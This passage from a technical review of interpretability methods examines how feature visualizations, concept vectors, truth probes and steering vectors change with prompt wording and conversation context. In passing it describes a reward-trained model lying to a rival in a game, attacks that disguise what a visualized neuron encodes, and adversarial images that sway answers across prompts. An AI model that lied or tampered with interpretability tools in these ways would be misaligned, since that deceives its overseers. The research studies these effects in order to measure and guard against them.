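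To check whether any strange-looking image would fail, the team repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no object from the classes the network was trained on. Photographs of the same kind still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That seems somewhat too strong for a test of one method on the output units of one network. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so the odd layout of the visualizations may account for part of the gap. But the result shows that an image can produce the right answer through an unusual path in the network, and two wordings could produce matching pictures because both runs found the same path.

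In the theoretical part of their study, Geirhos and colleagues examine what one can infer about a unit from its visualization. They treat the unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. They assume an ideal visualization, which gives the images with the lowest and highest activation and both values. Someone predicting f for a new image can always guess the midpoint between the two values and never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any function, there is another function with the same visualization for which the prediction is off by at least half the range for at least one image.

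The proof uses two functions along a line from the image where they are lowest to the image where they are highest. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs at once, reaches the maximum halfway and stays there. Both have the same ideal visualization, but their values at the halfway point are at opposite extremes, so any single prediction for that point must be badly wrong about at least one of them. A related theorem shows that one cannot even be sure whether a new image lies nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Both theorems hold for neural networks in general. Knowing that the function only rises or only falls doesn't help. Exceptions include constant functions and linear functions of a single input.

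These are worst-case results. They count an error on any image, including static that no camera would produce, and they do not show that training leads to such awkward functions. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. They also discuss earlier experiments in which people used visualizations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. The theorem allows for this, because a guess about a particular unit can be right without being guaranteed to be right. They add that the theorems could be extended to sets of several strongly activating images, since two simple functions can share the same five or ten peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks.

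The same argument applies to queries. Each wording q defines its own function f(x, q) of the image x, and an inversion finds one image where that function is high. The functions for two wordings can both be high at the same image but differ on others, or they can peak at different images but match on almost every photograph.

Later work has extended the attacks and improved the images. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) made the visualization of a "wolf spider" neuron resemble a Dalmatian while preserving the network's accuracy better than an earlier attack. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class. For five dog breeds, the resulting images landed among photographs of the right breed in the network's second-to-last layer, while those from a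 standard method collapsed onto a single point far from any photograph. This is encouraging, but the result is partly expected because the method optimizes for realistic activations. The test also used a layer in the part of the network where the visualizations in *Don't trust your eyes* did best.

### Three templates and ten seeds

Finding out whether a difference between wordings exceeds the noise requires measuring the noise. Suppose a researcher inverts a model for "dock" using three templates, with ten random starts, or seeds, for each template and all 30 starts different. The resulting 30 images form 435 pairs, of which 135 share a template (45 per template) and 300 do not. If the wording has no effect, same-template pairs should be about as similar, on average, as different-template pairs.

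The similarity should come from an image encoder that was not used in the optimization. A model can assign images optimized against it to the intended class even when another model doesn't recognize them. Görgün and colleagues found this when they tested DeepInversion, an earlier method, on two classifiers. Both classifiers assigned 100% of the images made from them to the intended class, but CLIP recognized the class in only 29.9% of the images from one and 10.0% of those from the other. For many VLMs, CLIP would be a bad choice because they use a CLIP image encoder.

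Here is how the results might look. All the similarities are invented for illustration, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Mean similarity (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Dock and dock, same template | 135 | 0.72 |
| Dock and dock, different templates | 300 | 0.66 |
| Dock and pier, same template | 300 | 0.64 |
| Dock and obelisk, same template | 300 | 0.32 |

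Changing the template lowers the mean similarity by 0.06. To test whether this could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the template labels among the 30 images, keeping ten of each, and recalculates the difference. If wording has no effect, the real labels are as arbitrary as the shuffled ones. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 shuffles give a difference of 0.06 or more. The probability of such a result by chance is then about 0.003, so the wording very likely matters. The researcher shuffles the labels of images rather than pairs because each image belongs to 29 pairs, so the 435 similarities are not independent. A standard test that assumed they were would give far too low a probability. Wybitul and colleagues also used a permutation test, to check that the vectors for "apple" and "orange" matched photographs of the right fruit.

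The test shows whether rewording the query has an effect, but to judge whether that effect is large, the researcher needs to compare it with the effect of changing the concept. Replacing the dock with an obelisk, with the template unchanged, lowers the similarity from 0.72 to 0.32, so rewording the query moves the image 15% as far as changing the concept. Replacing the dock with a pier lowers the similarity only to 0.64, so the same rewording effect is 75% as large as the effect of changing the concept. Both percentages are correct, but reporting only the obelisk will make the concept look very stable, so it is better to choose the comparison concepts in advance and include a close neighbour.

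Facets can also cause a difference in the averages. Suppose every image shows either a jetty or a container port, and the similarity is 0.8 between two images of the same kind and 0.4 between a jetty and a port. If one template gives five jetties and five ports and another gives nine jetties and one port, the mean similarity is 0.65 within templates and 0.60 across them. That difference is nearly as large as the effect in the table, although both templates produce both kinds of image. The wording changed how often each facet appeared, but not which facets the model accepts. Counting the jetties and ports from each template would show this, but the average alone would not.

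Ten seeds are few for such counts. If a facet appears in one run in ten on average, ten runs will miss it about a third of the time, so failing to find an effect of wording with so few seeds is weak evidence that there is none. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* averaged its measurements for the spider neuron over 100 independent runs and reported standard deviations of only 0.01 to 0.02. But results probably vary less between runs when an attack forces a neuron towards one picture than when the query is an open question about docks.

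### Matched seeds and neutral priors

One can also hold the random starts fixed instead of averaging over them. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained an image generator to turn a classifier's activations back into pictures. To see what a concept contributes, they reduced its component in the activations to a quarter of its original size, then generated one picture from the original activations and one from the altered ones, using the same random seed for both. They did this for five seeds and took the median difference at each pixel. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, one concept mainly affected the head and breast, and another the branches and leaves.

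To match runs when comparing wordings, the researcher gives each template the same ten starting images and the same sequence of random augmentations. Of the 300 pairs of images from different templates, 30 then share a seed. Only the other 270 are comparable with the 135 pairs from the same template, none of which share a seed. The 30 matched pairs show how much the wording changes the image when everything else is equal. Images from one seed may resemble one another whatever the template, so the researcher now shuffles the three template labels separately within each seed, which still allows about 60 million arrangements.

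If two pictures start from the same seed and the computation is otherwise repeatable, any difference between them must come from the change of wording. But a small change inside the model can produce a large difference between the pictures, because an inversion takes hundreds or thousands of steps and a slight change at the start can lead it to another facet, as the blended photographs did. One control is to run the same query twice from almost identical starts. If these images differ as much as the matched pairs do, the search is amplifying small disturbances, and the size of the difference is a poor measure of the query's effect.

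Matching doesn't help when the prior already contains the answer. Neukirch and colleagues had to give their text-to-image generator a prompt, and they chose "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", which names no object. When the generator received this prompt and the activations of a ResNet-50, the classifier's top prediction for the new picture matched its prediction for the original photograph in 63% of cases. As a baseline, they gave the generator a prompt that named the class, but no activations, and the classifier recognized the class in 68% of the pictures. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a class name in the prompt can evidently produce recognizable images without any input from the model under study.

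Other priors carry the same kind of information less visibly. Görgün and colleagues use photographs of the target class as their reference, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune start from averages of such photographs. These choices are reasonable for visualizing a class, but they bias a comparison of wordings towards stability, and the second concept makes this worse. Photographs of docks make the dock images more alike across templates, while photographs of obelisks pull the obelisk images away from them. This shrinks the effect of wording and increases the distance between concepts, so the ratio between the two makes the concepts look more stable than they are.

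A neutral prior, such as a penalty on noise or a sum of components at many resolutions, pulls the images for both concepts in the same direction and does not have this particular bias. Learned generators are harder to classify because, as Görgün and colleagues point out, they make it unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study. This remains true when the prompt is neutral. Removing target information may make the images unrecognizable. In that case, it would be more honest to report that the method cannot compare the wordings than to put the photographs back.

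### Showing one query's image to another

A more direct test than comparing the images with each other is to give the model the image made for query A together with query B, which shows whether the model itself treats the images differently. With three templates and ten seeds, there are 30 images, and testing each with the two questions that did not produce it takes 60 runs and no new optimization. With CLIP, the same test compares the image made for one caption with the vector of the other.

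The test needs a threshold for acceptance, set in advance. The scores of images made for B would set it too high, because optimization pushes them to extremes that photographs seldom reach. A fairer threshold is the probability that the model, under B, typically assigns to "dock" for real photographs of docks. The test also needs images that should fail under B, such as those made for a pier. If the only choices are a dock and an obelisk, almost any picture with water in it will pass.

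Suppose that A's image shows a jetty, B's image shows a container port, and the model answers "dock" for both images under both queries. The searches then stopped at different points in a set of images that both queries accept, so the difference in appearance does not show that the model has two concepts of a dock. The difference could come from the facet, the starting point or the regularizer. Each image needs to be tested under the other query, because B may accept every image that A accepts and also some that A rejects.

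If the model accepts A's image under query B, that doesn't establish a single concept either. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* presents a method for making adversarial images that transfer across prompts much better than those made by straightforward methods. An image can thus contain a pattern that makes a model give a particular answer to many questions, though a person sees nothing in the image to support it. If such a pattern explains the acceptance, the queries share a weakness rather than a concept. Acceptance under B is therefore weak evidence unless an independent model also recognizes a dock in the image.

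The model may reject the image under B even if it represents docks the same way under both wordings, because the image was optimized with A's words in place. The optimization could exploit any way in which pixels and those words together raise the probability of "dock", so part of the image may be a fine pattern that works only in combination with A. *Probing the Probes* notes that plain optimization towards a concept direction often produces high-frequency artefacts similar to those in adversarial examples. If such a pattern stops working under B, what remains may be a jetty too faint to convince the model under any question. In that case, we can't infer anything from the rejection about how the model represents docks under B.

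Several checks can help to exclude this. The researcher can blur the image slightly, shift it or add noise, and ask question A again. If the model no longer answers "dock", its earlier answer probably depended on a fragile pattern. The researcher can also use an independent model to check whether the image shows a jetty at all. The most informative check is probably to ask the original model both questions about real photographs of what the image seems to show, since photographs contain no pattern optimized for A. If the model calls real jetties docks under both wordings, the rejection was most likely an artefact of the inversion. If it does so only under A, the boundary of "dock" differs between the two queries.

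Continuing the optimization from A's image under question B would be less useful. Tiny changes can push many models to almost any answer, so even if a tiny change made the model classify the image as a dock under B, this would not show that the image had been close to the model's concept of a dock under B.

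## Probes under changed wording and changed conversation

Comparing two wordings through inversion is slow, and the optimization adds noise. With a language model, researchers can skip the image and compare the activations that the two wordings produce. They don't need to average over random starts, because a frozen model computes practically the same activations each time it processes the same text. The difficulty is interpreting a difference between two activations.

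### How far a rewording moves the activations

Even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change a model's answer considerably. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested eleven open language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and put each question into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question". For pairs of templates, they compared the activations and the log probability that the model assigned to the correct option. For small changes, the two are related by

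|Δ log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the two activations at a given layer, and ∇ log P measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the activation at that layer. If rewording the question left the activation unchanged, Δh would be zero and the answer would stay the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the length of Δh grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they examined drew images of the same class together through most of its layers.

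The contrast with the classifier is weaker evidence than it appears, because the distances are on different scales. For the classifier, they first scaled every vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do this for the language models. Activations in such models usually grow longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even if the angle stays the same. The formula also gives only an upper bound, since an activation can move far in directions that don't affect the answer.

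To remove the difference between two wordings at a single layer, Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's activation at that layer with the activation from a reworded prompt, then let the remaining layers run as usual. For Qwen1.5 4B on a test of science questions, the log probabilities for two wordings differed by 2.49 on average before the replacement, a roughly twelvefold difference in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the activation a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 at halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. It fell in all eleven models and on all four tests.

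They take this as evidence that the difference between the activations causes the difference between the answers, which almost has to be true because a model computes its answer from its activations. The remaining gap of 0.73, a factor of about two, is more interesting. Presumably, information about the original wording still reached the later layers through tokens that the intervention did not change, so aligning one activation does not make two prompts equivalent.

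The size of the movement doesn't match the change in meaning very well. In most of the models, a few typos moved the activations further than replacing the same number of words with synonyms, probably because a misspelled word breaks up into different tokens. Liu and Chu also estimated how much of the variation in the next-token score came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smaller versions of GPT-2. Some of the template's effect may have little to do with understanding the question, because several templates end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural continuation, while others stop after the last option.

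Part of the movement may be the same shift that a template adds to every question, which is m(t) in the earlier decomposition. Whether the activation moves along the direction that represents a concept therefore matters more for that concept than how far the activation moves.

### Directions that depend on examples

The direction depends on how researchers found it. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a concept direction derived from examples. To find one for stripes, researchers might collect fifty images of striped things and a larger set of random images, record the activations for all of them at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The CAV is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. A simpler method takes the difference between the two groups' average activations, as Rajaram and colleagues did for their steering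 vectors.

Drawing a new sample of random images gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild assumptions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this for images, tables and text, and for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, by computing 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300.

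Scores that researchers compute from a CAV don't always settle down in the same way. The best known is the TCAV score, which for stripes and zebras is the share of zebra images x for which

∇g(h(x)) · v > 0

Here h(x) is the activation, g is the score that the model computes from it for "zebra", and v is the CAV. The inequality holds when moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. Because only the sign counts, a tiny change in v can change the result for an image whose product is close to zero. If a class contains such images, the variance of the TCAV score levels off as N grows. One run might then give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5, the value for no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs with separate random images, which reduces its variance.

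The CAV still depends on the fifty striped images, which the proof holds fixed. A larger N gives a more precise estimate of how these images differ from images in general. The random images thus correspond to the random start of an inversion, and the chosen examples correspond to the wording of the query. Earlier studies that Wenkmann and Garreau review found that two sets of examples for the same concept can yield CAVs with low cosine similarity. The direction also varied with the layer and the concept's position in the picture.

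When an image generator supplies the examples, they also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared CAVs from real photographs with CAVs from generated images for 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. They inserted each concept's name into one of two prompt templates, one for a realistic close-up of a texture and one for a photo of an object "in action and in its natural setting". Three generators each produced 200 images per concept, and four image classifiers supplied the activations.

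The average cosine similarity between the real and the generated CAV was 0.54 for two of the generators and 0.59 for the third. Unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space usually have a similarity close to 0, so the two CAVs are clearly related, but the angle between them is still more than 50 degrees. The similarity also varied widely between concepts. For "cloister", the images from Flux and Stable Diffusion gave similarities of 0.85 and 0.89, and those from GPT-Image-1 gave 0.39. For "chequered", Flux had the lowest similarity, at 0.22. All three generators used the same template, so these gaps come from differences in how they turn it into images.

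To judge a similarity of 0.54, one needs to know how similar two CAVs are when both come from real photographs. Astolfi and colleagues split the images of each concept into pairs of separate subsets and found that the CAVs agreed more closely as the subsets grew. At every subset size, CAVs from generated images agreed more closely than CAVs from photographs. Generated images of a concept are apparently less varied than photographs of it, so their CAVs look more stable. Much of that stability comes from how the generator depicts a concept such as a cloister, and a researcher who checked only whether repeated runs agree would not notice this.

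Astolfi and colleagues did not vary the templates. Their results show how much the source of the examples matters, but not how much a CAV would change if the prompt asked for a sketch of a cloister or a cloister at night.

### Truth probes on altered statements

Truth is a convenient concept for testing the effect of wording, because researchers can often reword a statement without changing whether it is true. They usually report a truth probe's AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, which requires as much information as ranking them correctly.

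A probe trained on one wording may fail on another because the information has disappeared from the activations, or because the probe learned a feature that merely coincided with truth in its training examples. Negated statements help distinguish these cases. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but worked again in the middle layers. One explanation is that the early layers represent whether a city and a country belong together, and that the word "not" takes effect only later. In an affirmative statement, the city and country belong together exactly when the statement is true, so the training examples would not separate the two features.

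To find out whether the information itself is gone, researchers can train a new probe on the altered statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, training more than 2,000 probes across ten models from four families. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, inserting a negation, reversing the order of clauses as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish. For each version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activation at the last token. They also asked the model whether the statement was correct and used the probability of its answer as a third score.

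Haller and colleagues expected the scores to depend on how familiar the text looked, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is high when the words of a text are hard for a model to predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. The slope of a straight line fitted to this decline was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for the model's own answers. Across models, the neural network's slope on these statements ranged from −0.07 in Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a slope standardized in the usual way cannot be steeper than −1, so the numbers are better suited to ranking models than to judging how large the loss is.

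Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are themselves brittle, since even a probe trained on the altered text does worse. Training a probe on the altered text is a stronger test than applying an old probe to it. Negation was an exception. Both kinds of probe, when trained on negated statements, did as well on them as on the originals, so the failures of older probes on negation are due more to those probes than to the models.

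The conclusion follows less directly for the other alterations. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so information that had moved to another layer, or that was at any token but the last, would count as lost. They tried only a few layers, and in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, they tried none between layer 28 and the eighth from the end. Probe performance fell most steeply in this model, even though the larger Llama models' answers held up slightly better than those of the smaller ones. If a model can still judge a statement that its probe misjudges, the probe has probably missed something. Some typing errors may also remove the content, for instance by making a town's name unrecognizable.

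Perplexity isn't the whole explanation either, because translation lowered the AUC without raising perplexity. The flattest slopes are also hard to interpret. For the linear probe on Gemma 3 4B, Haller and colleagues report a slope of 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on all four datasets. This could mean that Gemma is perfectly robust, but a probe that never rose above chance would give the same result. Similarly, they left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because it started at an AUC of only 0.59, so its AUC had little room to fall.

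Training a new probe for each condition can also create differences that are not in the model. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth about it to an ally and lie about it to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either one. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reward to play the game, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore did contain the true value, though it may have been only a copy of the value in the prompt.

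Jayabahu then tested Llama 3.1 8B under 14 versions of its instructions and trained a new probe on the ally conversations from each. In conversations with rivals, a single probe trained once under a reference instruction had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 versions. The new probes' AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own could suggest that some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. A comparison of wordings should therefore report both a fixed probe and a retrained one.

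A probe also depends on which statements its trainer labels as true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) varied these labels for 21 models. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, statements from fiction (such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean), and statements about places and things they had invented. They first trained a baseline probe to separate the true statements from all the others. They then relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe. Of the true statements that the baseline probe had accepted, the retrained probe rejected fewer than 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

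When Dies and colleagues instead placed 100 of the fictional or invented statements before a question asking whether a true statement was true, false or neither, the models' answers changed much more. After a list of invented statements about cities, the median model no longer accepted about half of the true statements it had accepted before. After a list of fictional statements, the share was 17% or 27%, depending on which statements the list contained.

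The two halves of the study change different things, so together they don't show that models represent truth stably internally and only their answers change. Relabelling leaves the model's activations unchanged, so the low figures mean that true statements lie far enough from the rest for the boundary to stay roughly where it is. The list of statements changes the input, and with it the activations. Comparing the two would require applying the baseline probe to the activations that the model computes after processing the list.

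### Facts over the course of a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with conversations instead of lists, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote two sets of yes/no questions. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, should have the same answer in any context. The other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experience). In each set, "yes" was the factual answer about as often as "no".

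They gave the model each question together with an answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. In this way they could see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. A linear probe learned from the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. To summarize its output on a set of questions, they defined a margin:

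margin = Σᵢ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question qᵢ, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. Suppose that for the question about sound in space, the probe gives the factual answer, "No", a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changed the scores to −1 and 2, the question would contribute −3.

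A conversation can raise or lower both scores equally, but such shifts cancel out in the margin. A negative margin means the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order. A margin near zero is harder to interpret. The model may have stopped distinguishing the answers, it may distinguish them along another direction, or the margin may have reversed on some questions but not others. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses a finer measure for individual statements, which records separately how much added context turns a statement's truth vector and how much it changes the vector's length.

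In the first test, the user announces that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, and two examples follow, including one in which it places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Before this prompt, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples, even though the test questions were about basic science. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B as well.

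Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect which answer is appropriate in context. In an ordinary context that is also the factual answer, and Jayabahu's game has the same ambiguity. For the remaining experiments, they trained the probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by the facts in both cases. This required a direction that stays the same when the prompt reverses the model's answers.

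The researchers used this more robust probe to examine two longer conversations. In one, from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the chatbot starts by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers presented them to it as though it had, replacing the original chatbot's name with Gemma's.

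Over both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The probe now gave higher scores to the answers that the researchers had labelled non-factual, such as that the model experiences qualia. The reversal appeared around layer 24, where factuality first became reliably detectable, and persisted through the later layers.

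The model's own answers changed in much the same pattern. The table gives the share of questions that it answered factually.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
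| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The figures for identity suggest that generic and relevant questions are not sharply distinct. The identity questions were meant to be generic, but a conversation in which the model calls itself a god evidently bears on what the model is. The label "factual" is also debatable for some questions about consciousness. That is less of a problem for chakras, where the change was more extreme.

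To check whether the reversals occurred only because Gemma was reading someone else's conversation, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation again with Gemma itself. They kept the user's messages as close as possible to the original and got similar reversals. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels. It showed the same reversals on the topics of the conversations, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

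The changes seem to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any, perhaps because it makes less use of the context. Qwen3 14B could not serve as a check on the conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions factually to begin with.

Other concepts may behave differently. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that the directions became more similar as the discussion went on. This measurement differs somewhat from that of Lampinen and colleagues, who followed claims along a fixed direction.

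The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that predicts, from the activation at the token just before the answer, whether the answer will be "Yes". Pushing the activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the effect was much the same before and after. A steering vector that works as intended in one long conversation may therefore do the opposite in another. The experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction drives the model's answers, because that direction came from a token after the answer.

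### A role, or a changed representation of fact

The most likely explanation for the first opposite-day result is a misread probe. The longer conversations are different, because the more robust probe still ranked the generic answers correctly in the same context where it reversed the others. If the direction as a whole had changed meaning, the generic answers should have reversed too. It seems more likely that the direction kept its meaning and particular claims moved from one end of it to the other.

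Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role and its activations reflect what the role requires. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, in which one says they are conscious and the other denies it. After a few turns, the margin for the consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. This suggests role-playing, because someone weighing the arguments would be unlikely to change sides with every message.

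A sudden correction had a similar effect. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the model was being evaluated and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The probe's score can therefore diverge from the model's behaviour even without a reversal.

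Lampinen and colleagues also tested two science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request. A story about a civilization inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged. A story about a language model that gains consciousness and shares the tested model's name shifted it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. They see this as a sign that the role matters more than the content.

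But the stories fit the other view just as well. Someone who forms opinions from what they read would also learn little about the sun from a story labelled as fiction. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found a comparable effect in models' stated probabilities. When new information began with "Someone said that", the probabilities moved 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points less in the expected direction than when the prompt stated it outright. Discounting a claim because of its source doesn't require a role. With only two stories, differences in length or in how closely the questions matched the plot could also have affected the results.

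The agreement between replayed conversations and Gemma's own is also weak evidence for either view. Both use the same format, which marks the earlier replies as the model's own, so Gemma may be unable to distinguish the two.

If the model is only playing a role, we would expect it to still represent the facts that the role doesn't change, but nobody has shown such a representation for these conversations. The sturdier probe was an attempt to find one, but it was trained only to ignore announced reversals, in which everyone involved knows that the answers are wrong. A direction that tracks what the speaker seriously claims would fit that training as well as one that tracks what is true. In the chakras conversation, what the speaker claims differs from what is true, and the probe may have tracked the speaker's claims.

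Researchers could apply Jayabahu's remedy here by training a probe on activations from many conversations in which the model comes to defend something false, with labels based on the facts, and testing it on new conversations about other topics. The topics would have to be new because otherwise the probe could succeed by memorizing that claims about chakras are false. If the probe ranked the answers correctly in the new conversations, the facts would still be present in the activations, and the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found would be better described as representing what the current speaker maintains. If it failed at every layer and token position despite plenty of training data, there would be a much stronger case that the representation of fact had really changed.

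## How much of a steering vector comes from its prompts

A probe for truth depends on the statements it was trained on. Similarly, a steering vector built from contrasting prompts can capture any difference between the two kinds of prompt, not only the intended concept.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

The smallest possible contrast is a pair of words. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and adds the difference to the activations of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to make its text angrier. To test whether the words themselves would be enough, one experiment took the difference between the vectors that the model assigns to the two words before any layer has processed them, and added it at layer 20. This made the text at most slightly angrier. A difference recorded just before layer 2 had a much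 larger effect, though still smaller than that of the usual vector. Much of the usual vector's effect therefore seems to come from what the model computes as it reads the prompts. However, activations in the earliest layers are also smaller in magnitude, which may explain part of the gap.

A single pair gives no way to separate anger from other differences between the two words. Averaging over many pairs helps because accidental differences tend to cancel. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a method of this kind, contrastive activation addition, to build vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat. One behaviour is a preference for small immediate rewards. A typical question offers the model (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. Braun completes the prompt once with B, the impatient answer, and once with A, and records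 the activation at the letter in layer 13 of 32. With 250 questions, the steering vector is

s = (1/250) Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The subtraction removes whatever the question contributes equally to both activations. It leaves the difference between the letters A and B, but averaging removes most of that if the impatient answer is A about as often as B. The vector then contains whatever consistently separates the two sets of prompts, whether or not it relates to impatience.

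Braun then steers the model at the same layer and measures how far its preference shifts towards the impatient answer on 500 new questions.

### Seven prompt types for one behaviour

Braun tested how much the prompts matter by building each vector in seven ways, one for each type of prompt. A prompt could end with the answer letter, begin with an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, or include five worked examples. The seven types are all the combinations of one or more of these features.

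Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07, which is almost at right angles, to 0.86, depending on which two prompt types Braun compared. The similarity depends on how the prompts end as well as on their wording. If a prompt ends with an answer letter, the model will probably write a closing bracket next, whereas otherwise it still has to choose the letter. The highest similarities, from 0.61 to 0.86, were between types that all ended with a letter and also contained an instruction, examples or both.

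Despite these differences, no prompt type steered consistently better than the others. Every type shifted the model towards the intended behaviour on average, but shifted it the wrong way on 29–43% of the test questions. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type was usually hard to steer with the others, and the correlation across the 36 behaviours exceeded 0.8 for many pairs of types. Braun concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better prompts would not solve it.

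This seems right for the averages, but much less so for individual questions. The correlations across questions were far more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors could therefore increase impatience by the same amount overall but succeed on different questions. The test questions also all used the format without instructions or examples, which Braun notes may have favoured vectors built from that format.

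To predict which behaviours would be easy to steer, Braun measured the cosine similarity between each individual difference and the average. When the similarity was higher, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. But even the best steering vectors were rough summaries of the individual differences. In the most steerable datasets, the differences partly cancelled when averaged, leaving a vector about half as long as they were. If all the differences were equally long, they would be about 60 degrees from the steering vector on average. In the least steerable datasets, the differences were more than four times as long as their average, which under the same assumption corresponds to more than 75 degrees.

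However, agreement is a poor guide for choosing between prompt types. For most behaviours, ten pairs of prompts that began with an instruction and did not end with a letter were enough to give a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the one from all the pairs. These vectors steered no better than those from other prompt types. They probably agreed so closely because the same instructions appear in every pair, so their wording adds the same component to every difference. The concept directions that Astolfi and colleagues derived from generated images looked unusually stable for a similar reason.

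### Changing the instruction and changing the question

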